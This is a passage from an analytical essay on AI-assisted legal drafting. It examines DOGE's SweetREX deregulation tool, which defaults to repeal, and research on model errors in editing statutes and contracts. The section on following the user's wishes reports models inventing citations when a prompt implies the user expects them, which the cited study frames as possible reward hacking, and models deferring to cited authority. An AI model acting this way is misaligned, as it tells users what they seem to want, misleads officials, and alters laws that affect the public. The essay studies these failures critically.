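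The Tax Law Rewrite had the same difficulty. Its first act ran to 333 pages. A minister told the House of Commons that Parliament had enacted about 2,000 pages of new tax legislation over roughly the same period (Hansard, 2002). That total included indirect taxes, which the project did not cover, and some of the legislation already used the new style. A language model could prepare first drafts of the text, tables and notes much faster, but it couldn't resolve disagreements between two agencies.

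### Is speed worth some error?

People who want faster rewrites can argue that delay also does harm, because a confusing law wastes its users' time every year, while a mistake in a rewrite usually affects one provision and can be fixed. Suppose a clearer code would save each of 10,000 users two hours a year. Finishing it five years sooner would save 100,000 hours. If the rush caused twenty extra mistakes, and each mistake wasted ten hours for each of fifty people, the loss would be 10,000 hours, a tenth of the time saved.

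*Drafting issues*, from New Zealand's Inland Revenue, describes a large, temporary increase in corrections as an "inevitable consequence" of rewriting the tax law. One set of repairs to the tax legislation included about 115 minor items, such as wrong numbers and printing errors. That isn't alarming, given that the 2007 act alone had 2,800 pages.

The benefits of rewriting tax law are more doubtful than the costs. British officials had predicted savings of £40 million to £100 million from the 2005 tax act and £18 million to £72 million from the 2007 one. When Ipsos MORI (2011) evaluated the rewritten income tax acts for the tax authority, most of the professionals it interviewed could not put a figure on any savings. They generally liked the clearer structure and simpler language, and expected newcomers to benefit most. Lawyers were less enthusiastic, and a few people feared that the new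 wording had created ambiguities. Many questioned whether the project was the best use of time and money, because the underlying tax rules were as complicated as before.

There were only 35 interviews, and many users were still getting used to the new acts at the time, so the interviews don't show that the savings were zero. The evaluation's summary also gives no total cost for the project, so it's impossible to tell whether even the predicted savings would have justified it. But a government that accepts extra errors in return for clarity should have better evidence that the clarity is valuable.

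Adding up hours also treats all losses as interchangeable. A trustee who overpays tax can get a refund through a backdated amendment, but someone who serves a longer prison sentence because an editor changed an "and" can't get the time back, and a person who never learns of a lost benefit won't claim it. Speed is easier to justify for tax administration or reporting duties than for criminal law, and easier where a body like New Zealand's panel is ready to make repairs. Speed also requires telling legislators about the risk, because members who hear that a bill changes nothing haven't agreed to accept a few mistakes for a faster result.

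The 1926 Code quickly gave readers a usable single volume, and because Congress left the old statutes in force, a mistake in it could not take away anyone's rights. Congress kept those statutes because the Senate had objected to a new code, passed by the House in the early 1920s, that would have repealed them. A note at the front of the 1926 Code from Roy Fitzgerald, the chairman of the House committee, told readers to "Scrutinize it. Test it." and asked them to report any omission or misstatement while the Code was still only evidence of the law. He also asked how soon it would be safe to repeal the old laws. A century later, Congress still hasn't repealed the old laws behind half of the Code's titles.

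## The SweetREX tool and its rules for reviewers

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was much less cautious with SweetREX, its AI tool for repealing regulations, than Congress had been with the 1926 Code. DOGE expected any provision the software marked for deletion to be repealed unless an agency official objected in writing.

Most of the detail about SweetREX comes from instructions and slides that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) released after records requests from Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the administration's use of AI to deregulate. The main set of documents, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, opens with a guide for reviewers.

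The tool is named after Christopher Sweet, a college student who joined HUD for DOGE in spring 2025. The Independent reports that Sweet's job was to compare the department's rules with the statutes behind them and use AI to find rules to relax or remove. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* reports that by late May an official named Scott Langmack was forwarding an email thread called "HUD Dereg Spreadsheets" with the reviewer instructions attached.

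### From statute to final rule

The software analyzes regulations one section at a time. It gives the model each section along with the statutes that the agency cites as its authority, copied from the House's US Code website. The model then decides whether a statute requires the section, recommends keeping, deleting or partly deleting it, and gives reasons.

DOGE's slide on these inputs lists only statutes. Vulcan's system in Virginia also used court decisions, which can settle what a statute requires. DOGE illustrated the slide with HUD's ethics rules for its own employees, which are based partly on executive orders and other regulations. If the model is given only the statutes, it could classify a provision as not required even though a president ordered it.

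The results go into a spreadsheet with one row per section, and the work then proceeds in five steps:

1. Policy staff answer the model's finding with AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE. EXCLUDE takes the section out of the project, for example because another rulemaking already covers it.
2. In the sections they keep, staff review the clauses that the model has marked for deletion. They can reverse a deletion or add new ones.
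3. Staff recommend a notice of proposed rulemaking, a direct final rule or an interim final rule.
4. Lawyers upload the spreadsheet. The software produces a redline and drafts of both a proposal and a direct final rule, which the lawyers edit and send to the White House for review.
5. After the public comment period, the software groups the comments by argument. Lawyers adjust the groups and select the arguments they want in the final rule, and the software drafts it within minutes.

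The guide's advice on choosing a procedure is mostly conventional. It reserves direct final rules for routine changes and recommends a proposed rule for anything controversial. Its description of interim final rules is less careful. It compares them to a faster direct final rule, although they take effect before anyone can comment.

Sorting comments is the least new step. Cary Coglianese, a regulation professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said at a July 2026 panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces, and that software now does this quickly and effectively. At the same event, Jonathan Walter, a policy counsel at a civil rights coalition, feared that an agency might have AI discard every comment that mentions race or gender, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). The HUD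 papers contain no such proposal, but if the model puts an unusual objection in the wrong group, the lawyer who selects the arguments may never see it.

### Why keeping a rule takes more work than deleting it

DOGE told reviewers that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". The work that each answer requires follows from this.

| Model's finding | Staff response | Explanation required | What staff do next |
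| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | Agree | None | Fill in the administrative columns |
| Delete | Keep the section | About three or four sentences | Look for clauses to delete |
| Keep | Agree | None | Look for clauses to delete |
| Keep | Delete the section | About one sentence | Fill in the administrative columns |

Suppose an office receives 200 sections marked for deletion. Accepting every deletion takes 200 menu choices, while keeping every section requires writing 600 to 800 sentences. The DOGE team would then go over the office's changes with its staff, "at times" with a lawyer present. An office short of time can avoid most of this work by accepting the deletions.

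A reasonable argument for making staff defend their rules is that agencies let obsolete provisions accumulate partly because nobody has to justify keeping them. A three-sentence defense takes little effort, and if no one in the responsible office will write one, the provision may not be worth keeping.

That argument doesn't explain why deleting a section against the model's advice should require only a one-sentence explanation. The model has found that a statute requires the section, so deleting it carries more legal risk than most deletions. The software also uses the reviewer's explanation to draft the public notice, so the agency's justification for a risky repeal would start from a single sentence.

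The guide also says staff should ideally explain why a provision they keep is "essential" to the agency's mission, its statutory obligations or the integrity of a program. Many good rules are useful but not essential. A requirement to send tenants a reminder before a deadline might prevent many missed deadlines, but an honest official would hesitate to call it essential.

Rewriting a rule is harder still, because the spreadsheet is mainly for deletions. Staff can request small fixes to the remaining text, but must make larger revisions later, in the draft documents. The guide describes a substantive rewrite as a "last resort" for reducing a rule's burden. The tool therefore gives little help to an official who wants to clarify a confusing rule without changing its duties.

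### Nine criteria for deletion

DOGE gave the model nine criteria, which fall into four groups.

| Subject | A regulation fails if it... |
| --- | --- |
| Legal authority (1–4) | lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute; raises serious constitutional concerns; rests on an unlawful delegation of power by Congress; or decides a major issue without clear authorization |
| Cost, innovation and burden (5–7) | imposes costs on private parties that appear to outweigh the public benefits; unjustifiably impedes innovation or economic development; or unduly burdens businesses |
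| Repetition (8) | only restates a statute without adding clarification or detail |
| Race (9) | uses racial classifications or treats people differently by race, "regardless of intent" |

The guide attributes the criteria to *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, and to Executive Order 14219. *Loper Bright* requires judges to decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority, without deferring to the agency just because a statute is ambiguous. The criteria about cost or innovation must come from the executive order, because *Loper Bright* is about who interprets statutes.

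The first four criteria are difficult legal questions. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee said that *Loper Bright* is vague about how Congress can delegate authority, and that a language model can't make reasoned judgments about it. That is probably too pessimistic about current models, which can lay out the arguments on both sides of such a question. But the spreadsheet reduces the answer to YES or NO, so a reviewer may not realize that lawyers would disagree.

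The spreadsheet's first question, whether a statute *requires* the section, is also narrower than whether the section is lawful, because Congress often permits a rule without requiring it. Suppose a statute lets HUD set a reasonable deadline for appeals, and HUD chooses 30 days. No statute requires 30 days, so the model could answer NO and recommend deletion, even though the deadline passes all four legal tests. Readers could mistake "not statutorily required" for a legal defect, when here it would only mean that Congress had left the choice to HUD.

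The guide calls criteria 5 to 7 "high-level policy" considerations. An elected administration is entitled to give more weight to business costs than its predecessor did. But DOGE listed only the regulation and its statutes as inputs, with no evidence about costs or benefits. According to the slides, the drafts would include "basic economic impact", with more complex analysis in a month or so. Until then, the model would apparently have had to estimate from the text alone whether a rule's costs exceeded its benefits.

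Criterion 8 looks the most harmless, though text that seems redundant can still have legal effect. Criterion 9 mixes law and policy. Some racial classifications are unconstitutional, but because the criterion ignores intent, it could also cover provisions meant to detect or remedy discrimination.

These criteria summarize a much longer instruction. DOGE's slides mention "8k+ Words of Prompt Engineering", and one slide is titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". A person familiar with the records told FedScoop that models tend toward their users' preferred outcome. DOGE had already written its preference into the criteria, so it had little need to rely on any such tendency.

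### The sugar penalties

The guide illustrates partial deletion with section 1435.318, an Agriculture Department rule that sets penalties in the federal sugar program. DOGE probably chose this rule because it planned to offer the tool to other agencies after HUD, a plan Skerry also describes in *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*. The sample may be a mock-up rather than real output, but it shows what DOGE considered a suitable deletion.

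The sugar program can limit how much sugar each processor sells for food in the United States, which supports the price. The Commodity Credit Corporation (CCC), a government corporation, collects the program's penalties. In the sample, paragraphs (a) and (b) are in square brackets under the heading "Highlighted Partial Eliminations". The reviewer can use another column to keep a clause "slated for deletion", so the brackets almost certainly mark text to delete.

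Under paragraph (a), a processor that knowingly sells more than its share owes a penalty of three times the market value of the sugar involved. The same penalty appears in the U.S. Code's *Flexible Marketing Allotments for Sugar*, so processors would still owe it if the agency deleted (a). Unlike the statute, the regulation mentions "sugar products," and it lacks the statute's exceptions for export sales and sales that help another processor fill its share. But a regulation can't exceed its statute, so deleting (a) would probably change little.

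Paragraph (b), by contrast, applies when a processor ends the year with an unused share because it gave the CCC incomplete or erroneous information. For example, a processor might overstate its expected output, receive a share of 100,000 tons and be able to fill only 80,000. The CCC may then claim liquidated damages, a sum that an agreement fixes in advance.

The statutory section behind (a) has no equivalent of (b). Elsewhere, the U.S. Code allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for knowingly violating a sugar regulation, but (b) applies even if the processor didn't know its information was wrong. Without (b), the CCC might still be able to enforce the agreement as a contract, but it would lose the express rule that lets it claim damages for a careless mistake. Under the equivalence test, removing (b) is a substantive change unless the agreement gives the CCC exactly the same claim. The sample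 brackets (a) and (b) in the same way.

Deleting (b) would also affect paragraph (d), which requires any penalty under "paragraph (b)" to be shared among the growers of cane from "excess acres". In the current text on eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, (b) has nothing to do with acreage, while (c) penalizes growers who harvest too much land, so (d) was probably meant to refer to (c).

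Paragraph (f) has a similar problem. It exempts violations of "paragraph (d)" from a general penalty, although (e) is the paragraph with its own penalty. Both references look one letter out of date, as if somebody had inserted a paragraph without updating them. The same wording appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalties and assessments* (2014).

If an editor removes (b), the wrong reference in (d) will point to a provision that no longer exists. The next editor might delete (d) for that reason, and so remove the rule for dividing the growers' penalty. DOGE asks staff in its guide to list such follow-up repairs by hand, so somebody has to notice the problem and work out what (d) was supposed to mean.

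The section's history might have helped. The Agriculture Department amended the section in 2009 through a rule whose changes were all "required by the 2008 Farm Bill", according to USDA's *Sugar Program*. If that rule added (b), which would explain the outdated letters, the department thought at the time that Congress had required (b). A model given only the cited statutes wouldn't have that explanation.

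The sample leaves (c) unmarked, although the statute also contains the growers' penalty. This is defensible because (c) adds practical detail. For example, it lets a grower avoid the penalty by paying for an inspection that shows the extra cane didn't become sugar or seed.

### The plan to delete half of all federal rules

DOGE wanted to use the tool far beyond HUD. The Washington Post obtained slides dated July 1, 2025 about a "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool" that would analyze roughly 200,000 federal regulations. The goal was to eliminate half of them by the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration, according to the excerpt in Public Citizen's *WaPo*. Agencies had until September 1 to produce their lists, and DOGE would combine them into a "delete list" of 100,000 rules. Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that a White House spokesperson said the work was at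 an early stage and that "no single plan has been approved or green-lit".

The target is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tool only identifies what the law requires, because nobody can know before the legal analysis that half the rules will fail. An agency that has to find thousands of deletions has a reason to accept doubtful ones.

The slides also reported that the tool had already made "decisions" on 1,083 regulatory sections at HUD in under two weeks and written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A decision can be to keep a section, and even a decision to delete one only starts a rulemaking. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* nevertheless treated the HUD figure as a count of deleted rules.

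Three HUD employees told the Post that the tool had recently reviewed hundreds of lines of regulation, perhaps more than a thousand. One of them said it had made several errors. According to that employee, the output said in several places that a regulation's drafters had misunderstood the law, when the tool's own interpretation of the statute was wrong. This is one person's account, with no count of how often it happened. But under the guide, staff have to spot such an error and then write several sentences to keep the provision.

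The administration's later plans were much smaller. Its July 2026 regulatory plan targeted 702 rules, according to *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026). That total isn't directly comparable with the original goal of 100,000, because DOGE may have counted rules differently and one rulemaking can delete many sections. Still, the gap is so large that the original goal was clearly out of reach.

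### Checking the time savings

DOGE told HUD that the tool increased output 15-fold and saved 93% of the time. The slide behind this claim gives average hours per regulatory section for legal staff:

| Task | Lawyers alone | Lawyers with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research what the statute requires | 0 | 0 |
| Draft the rulemaking documents | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyze and answer 100,000 or more comments | 10 | 0.2 |
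| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

These totals don't match the headline figures of a 15-fold improvement and a 93% saving. Going from 30 hours to 1.2 would be a 25-fold improvement and a 96% saving. FedScoop gives totals of 36 and 2.4 hours, which do match the headline. Most likely, these larger totals include policy staff, who would do the research for which the lawyers have zero hours. That would mean 6 hours of policy work per section without AI and 1.2 hours with it.

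FedScoop describes the 36 and 2.4 hours as the time needed to review more than 100,000 comments. On the slide, those totals cover the whole process, and the comment review takes 10 and 0.2 hours. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), which draws on the first report about the papers, states that the tool processes that many comments in less than half an hour, which is consistent with the slide's 0.2 hours.

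Either way, the baseline of 10 hours for 100,000 comments is wrong, because it would give a reviewer about a third of a second for each comment. The former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to finish quickly. A realistic baseline would make the software look even faster. However, 0.2 hours is 12 minutes, which is enough time to run the analysis and perhaps skim its headings, but too little for a lawyer to check whether the groups represent what people wrote.

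Much of the 10 hours it takes to draft a notice deleting one section presumably goes not into typing but into working out what the section does, who relies on it and what else refers to it. If a lawyer spends only half an hour, the model must do that work, and the lawyer has little time to check whether it did.

At DOGE's estimate of 1.2 hours of policy work per section, the 1,083 sections in HUD's early results would have taken about 1,300 hours to review, or 16 people working full time for two weeks. HUD may have assigned that many people, but no one has reported that it did. If it assigned far fewer, either DOGE's estimate was too high or many of the "decisions" got less attention than DOGE thought they needed.

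### Did the staff make every decision?

DOGE answers most of these concerns with a line on its slides, "Agency Policy and Legal Teams Make All The Decisions". The design gives this claim considerable support, since no step lets the model repeal anything on its own. Staff can overrule the model on any section or clause, or exclude a section altogether. The guide calls for the policy group's leaders and the program's lead counsel to sign off, and reviewers who disagree can mark a row as a conflict to resolve. Lawyers edit every draft before it goes to the White House.

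But the formal power to decide doesn't guarantee that anyone has considered the question. Staff can agree in the spreadsheet with almost no effort, while disagreeing is laborious, and the policy review of a section ends once they agree to delete it. Sections marked for deletion can therefore get the quickest review, even though a mistake there would do the most damage.

The sign-offs also apparently don't stop the software from drafting a repeal from a row that no lawyer has approved. They are in a group of columns that the guide labels "for department organization use only", and it adds that the AI application doesn't refer to them. The guide doesn't specify what happens to a row that staff leave blank, but if deletion is the default, a blank row is probably treated as agreement to delete. A careful legal team would catch an unapproved row when it edited the drafts, but the tool would be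 more reliable if it drafted nothing until both sign-offs were complete.

The defense also depends on having enough staff. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The official was talking about AI in general, but SweetREX needs people who know a program well enough to recognize a bad deletion and have time to explain what is wrong with it.

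DOGE could have changed the defaults with little loss. It could have asked for the same number of sentences to justify keeping a rule as to justify repealing it, treated a blank row as a decision to keep, and listed legal findings separately from policy judgments. Staff would still have had the model's research, and officials could still have repealed lawful rules on policy grounds.

### Evidence that agencies used it

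HUD is not known to have written or repealed any rule based on SweetREX's output. One of FedScoop's sources said that neither the released papers nor the Federal Register can show whether it has. HUD's public inventory of its AI uses doesn't list SweetREX, and the department didn't answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had deployed the tool.

Later evidence doesn't fill the gap. Skerry reports that the tool was still in development when officials discussed it on a White House budget office call in August 2025, and that it is unclear whether DOGE has used it since. Democracy Forward says the budget office has rolled out the tool, but identifies no rule that resulted. *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (Bracken, 2026) describes HUD's newest reported AI project, which reviews grant recipients' spending rather than regulations.

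The closest confirmed example is at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which acknowledges using AI to repeal guidance documents in records obtained by Democracy Forward. Guidance documents explain an agency's policies but generally don't bind the public as regulations do. The group has also sued HUD and three other agencies to obtain the instructions they gave staff and the inputs and outputs of their AI systems. With HUD's completed spreadsheets, outsiders could compare each recommendation with the rules HUD later published and count how often staff disagreed with the model.

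## Errors and bias when language models edit legal text

HUD staff and House drafters have described errors in AI output without counting them. Researchers can count errors in an experiment because they know what the correct text should be. But most of their experiments use contracts, tax problems or ordinary documents, so the results may not fully apply to bills or regulations.

### Repeated edits to one document

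*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation. Each model was given pairs of opposite instructions, such as splitting a nonprofit's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then merging the files back in date order. A perfect editor would restore the original ledger, so any difference was damage. The model received each instruction in a fresh session, so it couldn't look back at the original.

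To measure the damage, software broke both versions into parts, such as a recipe's ingredients and steps, and scored their similarity from 0 to 100. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms cost nothing, while changing it to 800 grams cost a lot. The three best models and one older model scored as follows:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
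| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) but 59.9 on documents of 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words. The damage kept growing, though more slowly, when the researchers continued to 100 edits.

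A few large failures, each a loss of at least 10 points in a single pair of edits, caused about 80% of the damage. Many passages therefore came through intact, so a reviewer who finds no mistakes in a few passages has learned little about the rest. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. These errors are harder to catch in a legal rewrite than deletions, because a disposition table reveals missing sections but not wrong numbers.

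Applying these results to law is an extrapolation. The models had most trouble with tasks that reorganize a whole document, such as splitting, merging and sorting, and consolidating laws involves a lot of this work. But they did better on repetitive, highly structured documents, as many statutes are. The test was also harsher than most cleanups, because the models made twenty edits without access to the original, while an editor can go back to the old text.

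Giving the models tools to edit files and run code lowered the scores of the four models tested by an average of 6 points. However, the models often used the tools to write out whole files again, so the experiment provides little evidence about software that accepts only a list of replacements and leaves all other wording alone.

Progress has been fast. The GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 versions in the table came out only 16 months apart, and models released since then probably do less damage.

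### Applying amendments to German statutes

In *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, apply 908 actual amendments to four major German codes. German amending acts, like American ones, consist largely of editing instructions, such as replacing "3,000" with "5,000" in a rule on the liability of volunteer board members. The researchers told the model to make only the necessary changes and return the complete section, then compared the result with the text on the official website.

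The two texts matched exactly in 50.3% of cases, with rates of 76% for the criminal code and 30% for the income tax act. When the model had to apply several amendments in sequence (2.8 on average), only 20.5% of the final texts matched, roughly what one would expect if the errors compounded. Yet software that compares wording and meaning gave average similarity scores of about 90% or more in nearly every test. Baral found the same weakness in such scores using deliberately altered sentences from Quebec.

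An inexact match can be harmless, so a legal expert graded 100 of them by what would happen if the model's text were the law:

| Effect of the error | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Cosmetic | 13% |
| Meaning effectively unchanged | 14% |
| Limited or technical effect | 24% |
| Material change within the section | 36% |
| Major change, such as "may" for "must" or "and" for "or" | 12% |
| Threat to the law's validity | 0% |

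About 48% of these errors therefore materially changed the law. If the sample was representative, the model made a material error in about a quarter of all the amendments. The expert thought 78% of the errors needed only a small local repair, though someone would have to notice them first.

These results probably understate what current models can do. GPT-4.1-mini was not among the strongest models even in 2025. Some of the failures also came from the source text, because the researchers had to extract the amendments from multi-column PDFs, which garbled some of the text, especially for the tax act. They also had to assemble their own record of the correct versions.

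The accuracy of earlier systems depended heavily on their input. A Japanese program from 2008 that used sixteen fixed search patterns and no language model reached 99.47% accuracy on well-structured text, according to Prior and colleagues. A Greek program that read inconsistent PDFs reached only 37% at first. *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (Etcheverry, 2025) reports that an early French system that generated the amended text had a success rate of just over 63% on a difficult bill. For a plain "strike and insert" instruction, an agency with clean files may be better off with ordinary software.

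### Errors that change legal effect

In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small models draft nearly 9,000 contract clauses. One typical clause limited a provider's liability to the fees paid but left out the usual exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property. Overall, 23.9% of the clauses were ready to use, and 22.9% fell into the two worst categories, problematic and potentially unenforceable. GPT-5.4 Nano, the best of the four models, had 12.8% of its clauses in those two categories.

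These figures depend heavily on the scoring. Other AI models graded the clauses, people checked only about 10% of them, and one serious defect was enough to give a clause a bad grade. The models were also writing new clauses, and keeping an exception should be easier when a model is given the old text. But models also omit material when they work from a source. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed software specifications that models had written from food safety regulations. They rated the specifications highly overall but found omitted clauses and invented details.

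A language model editing a statute may alter numbers and cross-references. The clearest count of such errors comes from a study of a flight search assistant, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026). In 25 of 943 responses, the model corrupted an identifier, such as a flight number, in otherwise genuine results. Counting the rows would not have revealed these errors. The equivalent in a regulation would be changing a reference from section 214 to section 241, which may also exist. In the study, models invented data when the real data was missing and corrupted data when they had to repeat it. Supplying the statute should therefore prevent most inventions, but not copying errors.

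A cross-reference can also break when its text stays the same. In tests on office files, *DocOps* (2026) found that AI agents often made a plausible local edit but damaged the document's structure, including headings and bookmarks. If an agency relies on bookmarks to keep its cross-references current, such damage could leave them pointing to the wrong paragraph.

There is less evidence on whether models merge definitions that should stay separate. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tests whether models notice conflicting definitions planted in contracts, which is a different task from keeping two definitions apart. An act might, for example, give sick pay to every "worker" but redundancy pay only to an "employee". If a model replaced "worker" with "employee" throughout for consistency, some people on casual contracts could lose their sick pay.

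Language models can change text outside the passage they were asked to edit. *RCBSF* (2026) describes a system for revising risky contract clauses. When the researchers withheld the exact text to change, the system often altered unrelated clauses that shared the same keywords. Similarly, a model asked to raise the fee for renewing a license might also change the fee for transferring one.

Asking a model to correct only grammar doesn't always prevent it from changing the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three small models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, sometimes asking for grammar corrections only. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed one student's comparison, changing "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

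Readers may also trust a text more after AI edits have damaged it. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed texts through 100 successive AI rewrites and showed people either the original or the final version. People found the rewritten texts more polished and credible, although they contained less accurate information and fewer points of view. None of these were legal texts, and a trained lawyer reading a statute would be more careful. But a cleanup is supposed to make a text read better, so a reviewer can't treat better prose as evidence that the rule is unchanged.

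### Do models understand the rules they edit?

A model that understands a provision is more likely to preserve its effect. The newest evidence comes from *NitiBench+* (2026), which tested models on questions of Thai law. For questions about sections that the legislature had since amended, it compared 13 models' answers when they had the current text with their answers when they had the text in force at the time. If the amendment had changed the relevant rule, using the wrong version lowered the average score by 0.45 points. If it had changed only the wording, using the wrong version did not lower the score, which is fairly encouraging. However, each question tested only one set of facts, and two versions of a rule can give the same result on those facts and different results on others.

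Models are less reliable at pointing out contradictions unprompted than when asked to check for them. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, inserted contradictions into US tax cases. One case said that a married couple filed both jointly and separately. The models could decline to answer, but the four most accurate ones gave the same answer as before the contradiction 63% to 76% of the time. When asked whether the facts were consistent, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

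The models could return only a number or a blank, so they could not add a warning. A consolidation tool that accepts only finished text may have the same problem. If two provisions set different deadlines, a model might pick one and write a clean sentence, and the official would not know that the provisions had conflicted.

A model may also rely on the law it learned in training instead of the text it is given. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, changed the numbers in a well-known set of tax rules and cases. GPT-5 judged 98% of statements about the original cases correctly, but its accuracy fell to 85% when the rules changed and to 73% when the facts of the cases changed too. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99% to 75%.

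The researchers found signs that the models had memorized the original test, which would explain some of the drop. The new questions may also have been harder, because many of the false statements gave a tax bill that was only 1% to 5% off. When models had to calculate the exact tax, GPT-5's score fell only from 80% to 74%. Even so, an agency that wants to change a familiar threshold should check that the old figure hasn't reappeared elsewhere in the draft.

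Models can also apply the wrong version of a law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found that models could identify which version of a statute a provision came from 88% to 100% of the time, but often applied newer law to cases that the old law governed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found the same tendency on 312 questions about German statutes. Models also made the opposite error, applying superseded rules when an amendment was too recent to be in their training data. Supplying the version in force on the relevant date helped substantially. In a pruning project, the tendency to apply newer law could lead a model to call an old provision obsolete when it still governs existing leases or grants.

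### Invented citations

Early models often gave false answers about the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that in a 2024 test with questions about federal court cases, the rate of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Those figures cover all kinds of false answers, including wrong statements about real cases, not just invented citations. Newer models invent fewer citations than early ones did, but the improvement hasn't been steady. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) put the share of invented case citations at about 25% for GPT-3.5, 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

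If a document has 30 citations and each is equally likely to be invented, the chance that at least one is invented is about 31% at GPT-4o's rate and about 87% at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also tend to cite more cases, which gives reviewers more to check.

The best current models do better when they can look things up. In *NitiBench+*, they almost never invented a section of Thai law, and the rate of invented sections was at or near zero for commercial models with a search tool. Statute sections are easier to get right than court cases because there are fewer of them, all in one place.

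All these rates should be read with some caution. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written text against two versions of a national legal registry, built about ten weeks apart. About 15% to 21% of the citations seemed to be invented when checked against the first version, but only 0.1% to 1.1% did when checked against the second. Most of the apparent inventions were real provisions missing from the first version.

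People still file invented citations in court. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving them, 1,264 from 2026 alone. The count shows that users often don't check citations, but it isn't an error rate, since many more people now use AI for legal work. In a bill or regulation, an invented section number is fairly easy to catch with a search, but a real section that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch because someone has to read it.

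### Following the user's wishes

Unlike random errors, bias pushes many provisions of a legal code in the same direction, so even small changes can add up to a policy. One source of bias is models' tendency to give users what they seem to want.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested how a prompt's wording affects how often models invent citations. With a neutral prompt, models invented them less often in law than in the other fields tested. When the prompt implied that the user expected citations, the rate in law exceeded the rate in academic research and came within a point of the rate in medicine, partly because the models cited more, averaging 1.94 citations per legal answer. The experiment included models that hadn't yet been trained to act as assistants, so its rates don't describe commercial products. The prompt's effect still matters for rulemaking, because an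 official who asks for "the statutory authority for this repeal" implies that the authority exists.

Models can also defer to the appearance of authority. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), adding a citation to a claim increased false or made-up content on average in all seven models, even when the citation was real. True claims with fake citations produced the worst results, though fake citations reduced such errors in some models under certain conditions. The questions came from many fields, but if a similar effect occurs in legal editing, a memo citing the wrong statute could lead a model to the wrong conclusion about a rule. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that models are likely to build on a user's mistaken legal premises, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

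The wording of an instruction can change which rules look unnecessary, even if the model has no bias. For example, a hypothetical rule might require landlords to post fire inspection results in the lobby. If an official asks whether a statute requires the rule, the correct answer may be no. If the official asks whether tenants would lose anything without it, the correct answer is yes. A list built from the first question, which is where SweetREX's spreadsheet starts, will contain many more deletions. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to run the same provisions through the same model with each instruction and count how many recommendations change.

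### Political slant

The evidence for a political slant in AI-edited law is weak. The experiments on statutes and contracts described above measured accuracy, and a model can make many errors without favoring either side.

The closest evidence comes from experiments with essays. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the three models' revisions moved essays in a similar direction, often toward a more neutral or favorable view of self-driving cars. In a separate study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a model. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to take a neutral position. But these people had chosen to rely on it, and they may have cared less about the question to begin with. A shift toward neutral language isn't a partisan slant, but it could matter in law if it weakened a firm duty.

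Language models can write a government's case for changing a law. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared six models' reasons for 15 Romanian legislative changes with the official reasons. An AI judge scored how closely they matched, and the best three models averaged about 4.6 out of 5. The test didn't measure how well the models could argue against the same changes, so the scores don't show that the models were biased toward the government's position.

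A better test of political slant would use provisions matched in length and kind of legal authority, such as one rule protecting tenants and another protecting landlords. If a model consistently shortened or deleted one side's rules more often, that would be good evidence of a slant. A single lopsided list of deletions would be much weaker evidence, since one side's rules may be more outdated.

### Tasks that suit models better

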